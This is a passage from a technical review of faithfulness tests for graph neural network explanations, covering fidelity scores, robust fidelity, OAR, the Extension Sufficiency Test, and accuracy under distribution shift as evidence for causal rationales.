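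Varying the permitted subgraph size can reveal when a model encodes the label in its choice of subgraph. DIR remained 98% accurate on RBGV when it kept only 1% of each graph, which is too little to show which colour has the majority, so the choice must have carried the label. The check is less conclusive for solubility, where a single chlorine atom may be the real cause.

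## Testing faithfulness by changing the input

Most tests of faithfulness change part of the graph and compare the model's predictions before and after. Such a test can catch the model that counts red and blue nodes but returns a green or violet one as its explanation, even without a known answer. If deleting some red nodes flips the prediction while the green node is still there, the model used more than the green node.

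*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) defines a rationale as strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph alters the model's output, and strictly necessary if every change to the rationale alters it. A strictly faithful rationale is both. Nobody can try every change, so each practical test tries only some kinds.

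The altered graph normally goes through the whole model again, including the extractor. If a classifier receives only the rationale, changes to the complement (the rest of the graph) cannot affect its output, so testing the classifier alone would make every rationale look sufficient. Rerunning the extractor shows whether the complement influenced which subgraph was selected.

### Fid+ and Fid−

The simplest tests remove one of the two parts completely. Let p(·) be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the original graph G, and let C be the complement of the rationale R. Then

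Fid− = |p(G) − p(R)|
Fid+ = |p(G) − p(C)|

Fid− measures sufficiency and should be low. Fid+ measures necessity and should be high.

Suppose a GNN predicts class 1 with probability σ(4t + 0.5u − 2), where t is the number of triangles in the graph and u is the number of edges outside triangles. The input graph is a triangle with a two-edge tail, and the rationale is the triangle.

| Input | t | u | Probability of class 1 |
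|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | 1 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Triangle only | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Tail only | 0 | 2 | 0.27 |

Fid− is therefore 0.07 and Fid+ is 0.68, both good scores. If the rationale were the tail, the two values would change places.

*GraphFramEx* compares predicted labels instead of probabilities. In the example, the triangle keeps the label and the tail does not, so Fid− is 0 and Fid+ is 1. The framework also lets users choose whether to explain the model or the data. To explain the model, it checks whether the altered graph gets the same predicted label as the original. To explain the data, it checks whether removing a part changes the model's agreement with the true label. The two checks differ only when the model's original prediction was wrong.

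A rationale that includes the whole graph has a perfect Fid−, so sufficiency is easy to get by selecting too much. *GraphFramEx* therefore combines the two measures in a characterisation score, which with equal weights is

2 × Fid+ × (1 − Fid−) / (Fid+ + 1 − Fid−)

The score is low if either part is low. For the triangle, it is 0.79 with the probability version.

The framework's experiments test post-hoc explainers on node classification, using ten-edge explanations. Most explainers returned sufficient explanations on ten real datasets, but only three reached a Fid+ above 0.6 in any of the four settings tested. Saliency, which ranks parts of the input by the gradient of the output, had the best characterisation score overall but was among the worst at recovering the motifs planted in the synthetic data. An explainer's rank against a known answer is therefore a poor predictor of its rank under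 perturbation.

All the explainers scored lower on wrong predictions than on correct ones, and only Saliency still explained the wrong ones reasonably well. Auditors are often most interested in wrong predictions, and an average over all predictions can hide low scores on these. No explainer was best everywhere. On a graph of eBay transactions with 289,000 nodes, GNNExplainer was clearly the best at explaining correctly detected fraud.

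### Other ways to change the graph

Later tests keep the same two aims but change the graph differently. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues show that most of them fit one template. For sufficiency it is

average of d(f(G), f(G′)) over altered graphs G′ that contain R

where d measures the distance between two predictions. Necessity uses altered graphs that contain C. A test is then defined by its distance and by how it draws the altered graphs.

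| Test | Change | A faithful rationale should |
|---|---|---|
| Fid− | remove the complement | keep the prediction |
| Fid+ | remove the rationale | lose the prediction |
| RFid− | remove random edges from the complement | keep the prediction |
| RFid+ | remove random edges from the rationale | lose the prediction |
| Suf | replace the complement with another graph's | keep the prediction |
| Nec | remove a set number of edges from the rationale | lose the prediction |
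| Counterfactual fidelity | replace the extractor's scores with random ones | lose the prediction |

Robust fidelity has two parts, RFid− and RFid+. Suf resembles the swap in DIR, but Suf changes the actual graph and then reruns the extractor.

Counterfactual fidelity, introduced in the GMT paper by Chen, Bian and colleagues, changes the explanation scores instead of the graph. In their study of degenerate explanations, Azzolin and colleagues implement it by drawing new scores from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the graph's own scores, then giving the classifier the graph with the new scores. If the classifier relies on the scores, its output should change a lot. But the output also changes a lot when the classifier gets the label from a green or violet node, and the test never reruns the extractor that did the counting.

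### The objection from unfamiliar graphs

A GNN learns from whole graphs, so a graph with a piece missing may be unlike anything in its training data. The GNN's output on such a graph can then change, or stay the same, for reasons unrelated to the evidence it used in the original graph.

Fang, Liu and colleagues illustrate this in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* with a molecule that a GNN correctly classifies as mutagenic because of an amino group, –NH₂. An explainer wrongly selects a harmless carbon–chlorine pair. Given only this pair, the GNN still outputs "mutagenic", because its output is not meaningful for so small a fragment, and the wrong explanation gets a perfect Fid−. A correct explanation can also score badly, as when a GNN that relies on a house motif misclassifies the house without its base graph because it has never seen one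 alone.

Self-explainable GNNs avoid only part of this problem. Their classifiers are trained on small subgraphs, but Fid− feeds the rationale alone to the extractor, which is trained on whole graphs.

One response is to train a generative model on the dataset, use it to complete the rationale into a realistic full graph, and compare the GNN's predictions on the original and completed graphs. Fang and colleagues object that the generator learns the dataset's correlations. If molecules with chlorine in the training data always have an amino group too, the generator will attach an amino group to the carbon–chlorine pair. The GNN then correctly predicts "mutagenic", and the pair scores well because of the amino group that the generator added.

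### Robust fidelity

Robust fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes a random selection of edges instead of a whole part and averages over many draws. RFid− is

average of |p(G) − p(G′)|

where G′ keeps the rationale and loses each edge of the complement with a fixed probability. This helps if thinned graphs look more familiar to the GNN than isolated fragments do.

The removal probability determines how much more familiar the altered graphs look. Azzolin and colleagues remove complement edges with probability 0.9. A house on a base of 34 edges then keeps about three base edges on average, so the altered graph is close to a house alone. For RFid+, they remove rationale edges with probability 0.1. All six edges of a house survive with probability 0.9⁶ = 53%, so more than half of the altered graphs are identical to the original and provide no information about whether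 the house is necessary.

Robust fidelity also leaves every node in place, so it can detect evidence in the edges but not in the presence of particular nodes, such as the words of a review or the colours in the red–blue task.

### Scoring by robustness

Fang and colleagues start with a stricter test, which counts how many edges outside the rationale an adversary must add or delete to change the predicted label. If the rationale contains the model's evidence, this number should be large. But the smallest such change is hard to find, and for a very good rationale it may not exist. They therefore change edges outside the rationale at random and measure the average change in the prediction.

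To deal with unfamiliar graphs, their measure OAR (OOD-resistant adversarial robustness) gives each altered graph a weight. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress graphs and reconstruct them, first learns from the whole dataset. It reconstructs familiar graphs well and strange ones badly, so the weight is the reciprocal of the reconstruction loss, after normalisation. OAR then compares

Σ w(G′) p(G′) with p(G)

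where the weights w add up to 1. Suppose the original graph has p = 0.95 and three altered graphs have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The plain average is 0.63, which makes the rationale look poor. If the third graph is an impossible molecule and the weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the weighted average is 0.79.

OAR assumes that a graph the autoencoder finds hard to reconstruct is also one the GNN handles badly. This may not hold because they are different networks, and an unusual graph may be the one that reveals the GNN's hidden evidence. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that OAR shifts some trust from one opaque model to another. They recommend a simpler version, SimOAR, which drops the autoencoder and changes only a small share of the graph's edges. SimOAR assumes that graphs with equally few changes are about equally familiar. It is also faster, since training the autoencoder took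 93.7% of OAR's running time on the 70,000 MNIST superpixel graphs.

The evidence for both measures is their agreement with known answers. Fang and colleagues ranked six post-hoc explainers by recall against the ground truth and checked whether each measure ranked them the same way. They call the result a Kendall correlation, but the published values equal the share of the 15 pairs of explainers that come out in the same order. As counts, they are:

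| Measure | BA3 | TR3 | MNIST superpixels | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the complement | 11 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Filling in with a generator | 11 | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| OAR | 15 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| SimOAR | 14 | 13 | 14 | 12 |

A random ordering would match recall on 7.5 pairs on average. On the superpixels, the two older approaches matched it on fewer pairs than that, while OAR and SimOAR each ordered one pair differently from recall.

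This is a large improvement in agreement with the ground truth, but not necessarily in faithfulness. Fang and colleagues accept that the ground truth may not match the model's decision process exactly.

### Why some necessity tests ignore excess edges

A rationale that contains a triangle and 20 useless edges should score lower on necessity than one that contains only the triangle. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove that Fid+ gives the two rationales the same score, and so does RFid+. Fid+ removes the whole rationale, so the triangle disappears either way, and removing the useless edges too has no further effect. RFid+ removes each edge independently, so the chance of damaging the triangle does not depend on how many other edges are in the rationale.

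Nec instead removes a fixed number b of edges, drawn at random from the rationale. If r of the rationale's |R| edges are relevant, the chance of removing at least one of them is

1 − (|R| − r choose b) / (|R| choose b)

With b = 2 and three relevant edges, this probability is 100% for the triangle alone. Adding 20 irrelevant edges lowers it to 1 − 190/253 ≈ 25%, so the padded rationale gets a much lower score.

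The number of edges removed, b, must be the same for every graph in the dataset. If b were a share of the rationale's size, larger rationales would lose more edges and the penalty would disappear. If it were a share of the graph's size, the score would depend on the complement. For example, a rationale might have two edges, only one of them relevant, with b set to 10% of the graph's edges. In a 10-edge graph, the test would remove one rationale edge, which would be the relevant edge half the time. In a 20-edge graph, it would remove both, so the relevant edge would always be removed. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues therefore set b as a share of the average graph size in the dataset.

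One test compared RFid+ and Nec on GSAT rationales that kept either the top 30% or the top 90% of the edges in graphs from Motif2, a dataset with planted motifs. When the rationale tripled in size, RFid+ rose only slightly, from 18 to 21 on a scale to 100, while Nec fell from 54 to 34.

### Different tests, different rankings

The same paper proves that two tests of this kind can give scores at opposite ends of the scale. For a suitable model and graph, one set of changes leaves the output unchanged and another overturns it. Readers therefore need to know which changes produced a faithfulness score in order to interpret it. A bank that has to certify its explanations could choose changes that happen not to affect its model's output, and not disclose which ones it used.

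The effect also appears with ordinary models. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues measured sufficiency for LECI, GSAT and CIGA on Motif2, once by swapping complements and removing random edges, and once by only removing edges. They drew the altered graphs first from the training distribution and then from the shifted one. Higher scores are better.

| | LECI | GSAT | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution, swaps | 81 ± 3 | 78 ± 1 | 65 ± 7 |
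| Training distribution, removals only | 82 ± 3 | 84 ± 2 | 73 ± 6 |
| Shifted distribution, swaps | 83 ± 6 | 76 ± 2 | 85 ± 9 |
| Shifted distribution, removals only | 88 ± 6 | 79 ± 3 | 86 ± 3 |

Each model except GSAT ranks first in at least one of the shifted rows, and GSAT ranks first in one of the unshifted rows. Several of these changes in rank come from score differences smaller than the variation between runs. CIGA scores well below GSAT on the training distribution but above it on the shifted one, and that change is harder to attribute to chance.

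### When perfect faithfulness says nothing

For some networks, the strict ideal is useless. In the triangle example, removing one edge of the tail lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.92, so the triangle is not strictly sufficient, although it accounts for most of the prediction. Only the whole graph is strictly sufficient, because there is nothing outside it to change.

A large class of ordinary GNNs has injective layers, which means that different inputs never produce the same output. GNN designers want this property because it lets a network distinguish as many graphs as message passing allows, but it also means that any deletion within the network's reach changes the output at least slightly. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove that the only strictly faithful explanation for these networks is therefore the whole graph or, when an L-layer network classifies a node, everything within L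 edges of that node. This explanation doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so it reveals nothing about it.

Users can avoid this result by tolerating small changes, such as by requiring only that the predicted label stay the same. The triangle then passes, since every graph between it and the full graph gets a probability above 0.88. The score therefore also depends on the tolerance they choose.

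The proof does not apply to self-explainable GNNs, where the classifier is supposed to see only the rationale. In practice, information from the complement reaches the classifier by several routes:

- soft scores, which weaken messages from the complement without stopping them
- node vectors taken over from the extractor, which has already processed the whole graph
- pooling over all nodes instead of those in the rationale
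- operations that connect distant nodes directly, such as a virtual node linked to every other node

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues blocked these routes in six popular models and measured faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity. The simplest fix was to weight the pooling by the rationale's scores. On datasets where a small subgraph is expected to explain the label, this raised faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and left it unchanged in four.

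Replacing low scores with exact zeros had mixed effects. It raised the faithfulness of a model called RAGE from 33 to 46 on the molecular dataset BBBP, with no loss of accuracy. But for GSAT on Motif2, it reduced accuracy from 92% to 53% and faithfulness from 61 to 24. Exact zeros make a model hard to train with gradients, and training seems to have failed in the GSAT case.

On the sentiment graphs, most repairs lowered faithfulness. LECI's score fell from 26 to 13 with the new pooling. The models gave nearly equal scores across entire sentences, and an ordinary GNN did about as well on the task, so there may be no small subgraph that a faithful explanation could pick out.

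Closing every route would still not guarantee sufficiency. If changing the complement makes the extractor select a different subgraph, the prediction can change too, even though the classifier uses only the selected subgraph. The red–blue model fails in this way.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Azzolin and colleagues designed the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) for such cases. It considers every graph that contains the rationale and lies within the original, and it takes the largest change in prediction instead of the average:

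EST(R, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)) over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

One example graph has three red nodes, two blue, one green and one violet. As before, the model uses violet to signal a blue majority and green to signal anything else, and its classifier outputs 0.5 if it receives neither. For this graph, the rationale is the green node and the prediction is 0.

| Test | Altered graph | Prediction | Verdict on the green node |
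|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | green node only | 0 | sufficient |
| RFid− | all seven nodes, fewer edges | 0 | sufficient |
| Fid+ | everything except the green node | 0.5 | necessary |
| EST | green, violet and the two blue nodes | 1 | not sufficient |

Fid− does not detect the problem because the green node alone has zero red and zero blue nodes, and the extractor resolves this tie in favour of green. RFid− does not detect it because removing edges does not change the number of nodes of each colour. Fid+ even gives the rationale a good score, because the classifier uses the green node as its signal for the label, so removing that node always disturbs the output. Necessity tests therefore cannot be relied on to expose a degenerate explanation, even when Fid+ is combined with Fid−.

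EST finds the flaw when it drops the red nodes and keeps the blue and violet ones. If it could try every subgraph of G that contains R, and counted any change of label as a failure, it would accept every prime implicant explanation and reject any trivial explanation that was not also a prime implicant one.

A graph with many nodes has too many subgraphs to try them all, so in practice EST samples them. It keeps each non-rationale node with probability one half, then does the same for the edges between the remaining nodes. In the small example, 6 of the 32 possible selections of red and blue nodes contain more blue than red, so fifty samples will almost certainly include one.

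Degenerate rationales are harder to detect in larger graphs. With 60 red and 40 blue nodes, a sample has a blue majority only about 1.8% of the time, so 50 samples have about a 60% chance of including one. With 70 red and 30 blue, that chance falls to about 0.1%. A degenerate rationale can therefore pass simply because the majority is large.

EST takes the maximum change in the prediction because an average can hide rare changes. With the same numbers, if only 1.8% of the altered graphs change the prediction, the average change is below 0.02 and the green node looks almost perfectly sufficient.

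### Testing the tests on known failures

Researchers had usually validated faithfulness tests by comparing them with ground-truth explanations or by adding noise to explanations step by step. Azzolin and colleagues instead built rationales they knew to be unfaithful. They trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN both to predict the label and to give high scores to chosen nodes that carry little or no information about it. The chosen nodes were the green and violet nodes in the colour data, patches in two corners of the digit images, hydrogen or carbon atoms in MUTAG, and the comma or full stop in the sentiment graphs. The models remained accurate, so they must have used other parts of the graph.

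Each test then used up to 50 altered graphs per rationale. A sufficiency test rejected the rationale if any of them changed the prediction or made it very uncertain. To check that the tests did not reject everything, Azzolin and colleagues also trained models to return all the relevant nodes, for example every red node in a graph with a red majority. The table gives the percentage of rationales rejected, as a range over the three models.

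| Test | Colours, unfaithful | Colours, sufficient | Digits, unfaithful | Digits, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32 | 1 | 65–93 | 1–22 |
| RFid− | 0–11 | 0–1 | 99 | 1–15 |
| Suf | 0–3 | 76–93 | 99 | 35–86 |
| Counterfactual fidelity | 5–50 | 13–57 | 91–95 | 7–93 |
| EST | 48–49 | 1 | 100 | 1–7 |

A good test rejects most unfaithful rationales and few sufficient ones. On the digits, nearly every test rejected most of the unfaithful rationales, but Suf and counterfactual fidelity also rejected many of the sufficient ones, so their apparent success is partly due to rejecting rationales indiscriminately. EST separated the two groups best on both datasets.

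Suf scored the two groups the wrong way round on the colours because its implementation takes the new complement from a graph with the same label. If the rationale is a green node from a graph with a red majority, the new complement also has a red majority, so the extractor selects green again and the prediction stays the same. If the rationale is a set of three red nodes, the new complement may contain 20 blue ones. The prediction then correctly changes, because the altered graph has a blue majority. The swap tests whether the rationale determines the label whatever the complement, and no fixed set of nodes does this under a majority rule.

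The necessity tests did no better. Fid+ rejected only 4–5% of the unfaithful rationales on MUTAG and 15–27% on the colour graphs. EST rejected 94–97% on MUTAG and 49–62% on the sentiment graphs, where RFid− rejected 4–14%.

Using more altered graphs improves EST but not the other tests. For GSAT on the colour data, EST's rejection rate rose steadily to about 65% as the number of altered graphs increased towards 1,000. The other tests' rates stayed the same or levelled off at around 17%, because the changes they allow rarely reverse the majority.

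These differences also matter for models that nobody has manipulated. In one ordinary training run on the colour data, GSAT produced trivial explanations, selecting a single red node for a red majority and a single blue node for a blue one. Fid− rejected 0.9% of these rationales and RFid− none, while EST rejected 58.7%.

### What EST can miss or wrongly reject

EST makes the problem of unfamiliar graphs worse in one respect, since a single strange graph among 50 is enough to reject a faithful rationale. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they prefer false alarms to unfaithful explanations that pass. They argue that an auditor without access to the model or the data distribution cannot tell whether a prediction changed because the graph was odd or because the test removed something the model needed. In their experiment, sufficient rationales produced at most 7% false alarms, though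 only two datasets were simple enough for this check.

EST also cannot detect redundancy, because it tests only for evidence that the rationale leaves out. A rationale that consists of the whole graph therefore always passes. Nec penalises such a rationale for its unneeded edges, so the two tests work better together than either does alone.

Finally, EST deletes parts of the graph but does not recolour them, so it can miss a model's dependence on colour. Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT and SMGNN on digit graphs in which the colour of two corner patches indicated the class. They also trained the models to return only the digit as the rationale, as a human would expect. EST rejected 51–54% of these rationales, Fid− 45–51% and RFid− 0–16%. But when Azzolin and colleagues gave the corners the colours of a different class, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT.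 The models therefore depended on the colours for almost every prediction, and even EST, the strictest test, missed this for about half of the rationales.

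## Accuracy under distribution shift as evidence

Azzolin and colleagues showed that the digit models depended on corner colours by breaking the link between colour and class and then measuring accuracy. Researchers studying causal and invariant rationales rely heavily on tests like this. They train a model on data that contain a shortcut, test it on data where the shortcut fails, and take high accuracy as a sign that the rationale is the causal subgraph.

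### From the rationale to accuracy, and back

The inference is sound in one direction, given three conditions:

- The rationale contains the causal subgraph C.
- The classifier has learned how C determines the label.
- Nothing outside C affects the prediction.

If a model predicts from the causal subgraph alone, its accuracy does not change when the link between the spurious subgraph and the label changes, as long as the test graphs contain the same kinds of causal subgraph as the training graphs.

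The converse does not hold, because a model can stay accurate under distribution shift even when its rationale is not the causal subgraph. The model that counts red and blue nodes and returns a violet node as its rationale stays accurate on any graphs whose nodes it can count, though the violet node is never the causal subgraph. A model whose rationale is a house and half a tree can also be perfectly accurate if its classifier ignores the tree. The shift may also leave the shortcut intact. If the test graphs are larger than the training graphs but 90% of houses still sit on trees, a model that looks only at the base remains 90% accurate.

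Low accuracy also does not show whether the extractor or the classifier failed. The extractor may find every house motif while the classifier misclassifies those whose node features have changed.

Accuracy measures the whole model, and a model can be accurate without selecting any subgraph. On Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, GSAT ranked motif edges well but classified fewer test graphs correctly than the plain PNA network it was built on. High accuracy does show that a model does not rely only on the shortcut that the test breaks.

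### DIR's results

Wu and colleagues compared DIR with ERM and several other methods in 2022. The table shows five of the models. SAG pooling selects nodes inside the network, and GSN adds counts of small patterns to message passing without selecting a rationale. The figures are percentage accuracies, except those for the molecules tested against HIV, which are ROC-AUCs.

| | Balanced | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 | MNIST-75sp | Graph-SST2 | HIV |
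|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.0 | 39.7 | 38.9 | 33.6 | 12.7 | 81.4 | 76.2 |
| SAG pooling | 45.2 | 43.8 | 40.5 | 33.6 | 14.3 | 80.2 | 73.3 |
| GSN | 43.2 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 32.6 | 19.0 | 82.5 | 74.5 |
| IRM | 42.3 | 41.3 | 40.2 | 35.1 | 18.6 | 81.0 | 74.5 |
| DIR | 47.0 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 39.9 | 20.4 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

DIR is best in every column. Its lead is clearest at b = 0.9, where it beats ERM by 6.3 points and the results vary between runs by only about one point. At weaker biases, its lead over SAG pooling is smaller than the 6-to-8-point variation in SAG pooling's results.

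DIR's accuracy on Spurious-Motif is low in absolute terms. Guessing gives 33.3%, and a model that recognised the motif in a share q of the test graphs and guessed on the rest would have an accuracy of q + (1 − q)/3. DIR's 39.9% corresponds to q = 10%, and its 47.0% on balanced data to q = 21%. Accuracy this low is poor evidence that DIR's rationales are the causal subgraphs, however far it exceeds ERM's.

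The balanced column also shows that much of DIR's lead over ERM has little to do with shortcuts, since DIR leads by 4.0 points even when motif and base are unrelated in the training data. From balanced data to b = 0.9, ERM's accuracy falls by 9.4 points and DIR's by 7.2, so DIR's better resistance to the shortcut accounts for about 2.2 points. This may be an underestimate, because ERM has reached chance level and can hardly fall further.

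Wu and colleagues gave IRM and the two other robust training methods in the study randomly chosen groups as environments, which are no more useful than ordinary mini-batches. The comparison therefore shows that DIR does better than these methods when nobody has recorded the environments, but not how they would do with real ones.

The validation set without the spurious link also helped. It did not favour DIR, because Wu and colleagues used the same training settings for every model. But a chemist with data from one laboratory has no such validation set.

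On the other datasets, the shifts do not clearly target a spurious subgraph. In MNIST-75sp, the test images have random noise added to their node features, including those of the digit itself. DIR's accuracy was only 20.4%, compared with 10% for guessing, and GSN came within 1.4 points of DIR without a rationale. Graph-SST2 separates sentences by the average number of links per word, and GSN came within a point of DIR there.

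On the HIV data, DIR beat ERM by 0.85 points, less than the 1.14 points by which ERM's results varied between runs. All nine other models in the study scored below ERM. One of them was DIR without the variance term, so swapping complements alone brought no gain on these molecules.

A more recent result suggests that the added noise is not the only reason DIR struggles with digits. In the 2026 experiments by Azzolin and colleagues on MNIST superpixels, DIR reached 41.8% accuracy with a spread of 20.6 points, so its accuracy depended heavily on the training run. GSAT reached 94.7%, which shows that the task is learnable. The setup differs from DIR's noisy test set, so the rise from 20.4% to 41.8% is not evidence that DIR improved.

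### Newer benchmarks and the ordinary GNN

Researchers now often use GOOD and DrugOOD, two collections of graph datasets with prepared shifts between training and test data. In 2025, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues tested three models on datasets from both. They also trained a standard GIN without any method for handling shifts. LBAPcore, from DrugOOD, contains drug-like molecules labelled by how well they bind to a target, and SST2, from GOOD, contains sentences.

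| | LBAPcore | SST2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GIN | 69.7 | 79.7 |
| LECI | 71 ± 1 | 83 ± 1 |
| GSAT | 70 ± 3 | 79 ± 4 |
| CIGA | 69 ± 1 | 76 ± 6 |

On the molecules, only LECI is noticeably ahead, by about 1.3 points, and it receives environment labels that the standard GIN does not. The HIV results look similar, with one method slightly ahead of ERM and the rest behind. Two datasets are too few to show how often invariant training helps on real molecules, but the gains on both are small enough that a well-tuned ordinary GNN might match them.

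LECI's lead on the sentences is larger, at 3.3 points, but it is still weak evidence for LECI's rationales because the explanations on both datasets tend to cover the whole graph with nearly equal scores. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues doubt that these popular datasets are suitable for evaluating subgraph explanations. LECI's training may improve the prediction without finding a causal subgraph.

### A correct subgraph does not make a model invariant

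Accuracy can also fall sharply when the extractor always selects exactly the parts of the graph that stay constant across environments. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove that if the rationale selected this way is not strictly sufficient, the model's prediction is not invariant. Without strict sufficiency, some change to the rest of the graph alters the output, and since the rest of the graph varies between environments, the output can vary too.

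Suppose an extractor ranks the edges of the house first in every graph, but its soft scores still pass some of the base to the classifier. The classifier gives "house" a probability of σ(3) = 0.95 when the base is a tree and σ(−1) = 0.27 when it is a wheel. If 90% of the houses in the training data are attached to trees and 10% to wheels, the average probability of the correct label is 0.88. With equal numbers of trees and wheels, the average falls to 0.61, even though the rationale is the house in every graph and would score perfectly against the known answer.

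The recoloured digits are an extreme case, because there the rationale was the digit itself.

Training objectives for invariance mostly concern the selected subgraph, as Azzolin, Longa and colleagues point out, and neglect how the classifier uses it. They also derive a bound on how much a model's fit can change between the training distribution and a shifted one:

|average p(Y | G) in training − average p(Y | G) after the shift| ≤ average of [k₁(T + T′) + k₂(F + F′) + (U + U′)]

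Here p(Y | G) is the probability the model gives the correct label. T measures how much the rationale's edges differ from those of the true invariant subgraph, F does the same for node features, and U measures how much the prediction changes when the complement changes. The primed terms are the same quantities on the shifted data. The constants k₁ and k₂ limit how quickly the model's output can change with its input, and the average is over all invariant subgraphs.

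The proof compares graphs that share an invariant subgraph. The model's predictions for two such graphs can differ because it selected the wrong part in one of them, which T and F capture, or because the complement influenced the output, which U captures. The proof adds these contributions using the triangle inequality. Papers that check only whether the selected edges are right therefore leave out two of the three sources of instability.

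The bound guarantees a stable fit when all its terms are small, but the fit can also be stable when some of them are large. For example, a classifier that gives each of three classes a probability of one third has no gap in fit between the two distributions, whatever its extractor selects. The bound also has no term for necessity, so a rationale that consists of the whole graph can make U zero, though it would increase T because it differs from the invariant subgraph.

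To test the connection, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues combined each model's plausibility and faithfulness into one score and compared it with the gap between the two distributions in the probability the model gave the correct label. The correlation was −0.83, so models with better rationales tended to have smaller gaps. When the gap was measured in accuracy instead, the correlation was −0.74. The reported p-values, 0.01 and 0.02, are consistent with a sample of only about nine points. Because the score combines plausibility and faithfulness, the correlation cannot show how much faithfulness contributes by itself.

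Their experiments that block the routes from the complement to the classifier give more direct evidence, because they change one model at a time. The table shows some of the results on shifted test data, including those for score-weighted pooling and exact zeros. CMNIST is a set of coloured digits whose colours change in the test set.

| Dataset | Model and repair | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
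| CMNIST | LECI, pooling | 26 → 58 | 48 → 58 |
| CMNIST | LECI, all repairs | 26 → 75 | 48 → 61 |
| Motif2 | CIGA, pooling | 46 → 45 | 38 → 54 |
| Motif2 | GSAT, pooling | 75 → 59 | 58 → 60 |
| Motif2 | GSAT, exact zeros | 75 → 86 | 58 → 42 |
| LBAPcore | LECI, exact zeros | 71 → 72 | 43 → 24 |

LECI's results on the coloured digits match the theory. Blocking the routes from outside the rationale to the classifier nearly tripled LECI's accuracy, presumably because colour had been reaching the classifier through them.

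On Motif2, GSAT's rationales overlapped with the planted motifs by only about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet its accuracy on shifted data was 75%. Accuracy fell to 59% when the new pooling tied the prediction more closely to those rationales. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues regard this drop as the natural result of relying on an explanation that misses the motif. The original 75% must have depended partly on parts of the graph ranked low in the rationale, so it did not show that the rationale was right.

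In the last two rows, accuracy rises or holds while faithfulness drops sharply. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the faithfulness score also includes necessity, which may account for the drop. But it does show that we can't infer a model's faithfulness from its accuracy under a shift.

### The Explanation-Generalization Score

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed the Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS), which judges a post-hoc explainer by whether its explanations help a new GNN predict accurately under distribution shift. They reason that a GNN made to focus on causal nodes should transfer better than one free to use any node. The procedure has six steps.

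1. Divide a dataset into four groups by some property, such as molecular weight, and train an ordinary GNN on one group.
2. Run the explainer on this GNN and keep the top 30% of the nodes in each graph.
3. Find the connected pattern that occurs most often among the kept nodes. It must have at least three nodes in synthetic graphs and two in molecules.
4. Mark every occurrence of that pattern as relevant and all other nodes as irrelevant.
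5. Train a new GNN with a penalty on its sensitivity to irrelevant nodes.
6. Measure both GNNs on the other groups and compute the relative gain.

The loss in step 5 is

cross-entropy + λ Σ (a(v) Σ ∇_v ln p(c))²

The outer sum runs over nodes v and the inner sum over classes c. The factor a(v) is 1 for irrelevant nodes and 0 for relevant ones, and the gradient ∇_v measures how the output responds to a small change at node v. Zhang and colleagues push the gradients of irrelevant nodes towards zero because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients of relevant nodes should be.

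The score for an explainer is

EGS = 100% × (guided accuracy − ordinary accuracy) / ordinary accuracy

with both accuracies measured on shifted data. Zhang and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class.

The experiment covers two synthetic datasets and two of real molecules. TRIANGLE and PENTAGON each have 750 graphs, half with intact motifs and half with one edge missing from every motif. The molecular datasets are MUTAG, with 4,592 molecules, and FC, with 1,946 molecules labelled by whether they contain fluoride and a carbonyl group. Five-fold cross-validation across all properties and groups gives 280 training sets. On each set, Zhang and colleagues trained ten models with each of four GNN designs: an ordinary GNN, one guided by the ground truth and one for each of eight explainers. They trained 11,200 models in total.

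They first checked the premise by guiding GNNs with ground-truth explanations. With graph attention networks, all 32 scores in their main comparison were positive, with a median of about 3.5%. The two highest were 10.58% on TRIANGLE, for a shift in the number of motifs, and 10.35% on MUTAG, for a shift in molecular weight. The lowest was 0.01%, also on MUTAG.

The molecular results are partly due to how Zhang and colleagues prepared the data. They removed every molecule whose label disagreed with the annotated groups, as Agarwal and colleagues did with MUTAG. Guidance towards those groups would help less in the original data, where other structures can matter too.

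Explainers did worse than the ground truth. On MUTAG, with molecular weight as the property, most explainers had positive scores well below the ground truth's. Input × Gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient, had negative scores for two of the four groups.

On TRIANGLE, many explainers scored exactly zero. The most common three-node pattern was often a path, which occurs almost everywhere in a connected graph. Step 4 then marks every node as relevant, so the penalty has no effect and the new GNN is trained exactly like the ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these zeros mainly reflect their way of extracting patterns. An explainer that highlighted whole triangles in 40% of the graphs and paths in the rest could score zero, the same as one that selected nodes at random.

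Reducing each explainer to one pattern is also a problem for molecules. MUTAG has several toxic groups. If the most common pattern comes from one of them, step 4 labels the atoms in the other groups as irrelevant, and the new GNN learns to ignore real causes.

### How far the score can be trusted

For each group, Zhang and colleagues report the highest of the three gains on the remaining groups, which favours positive scores. If guidance had no effect and each gain were independently as likely to be positive as negative, at least one of the three would be positive seven times out of eight. All 32 scores would then be positive with a probability of only about 1.4%, so guidance probably does help. But the typical gain on a new distribution must be smaller than the reported one.

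Because each score is the best of three, a negative score means the guided GNN did worse on all three shifted sets. With GIN as the network, guidance by the ground truth gave negative scores on FC for two groups.

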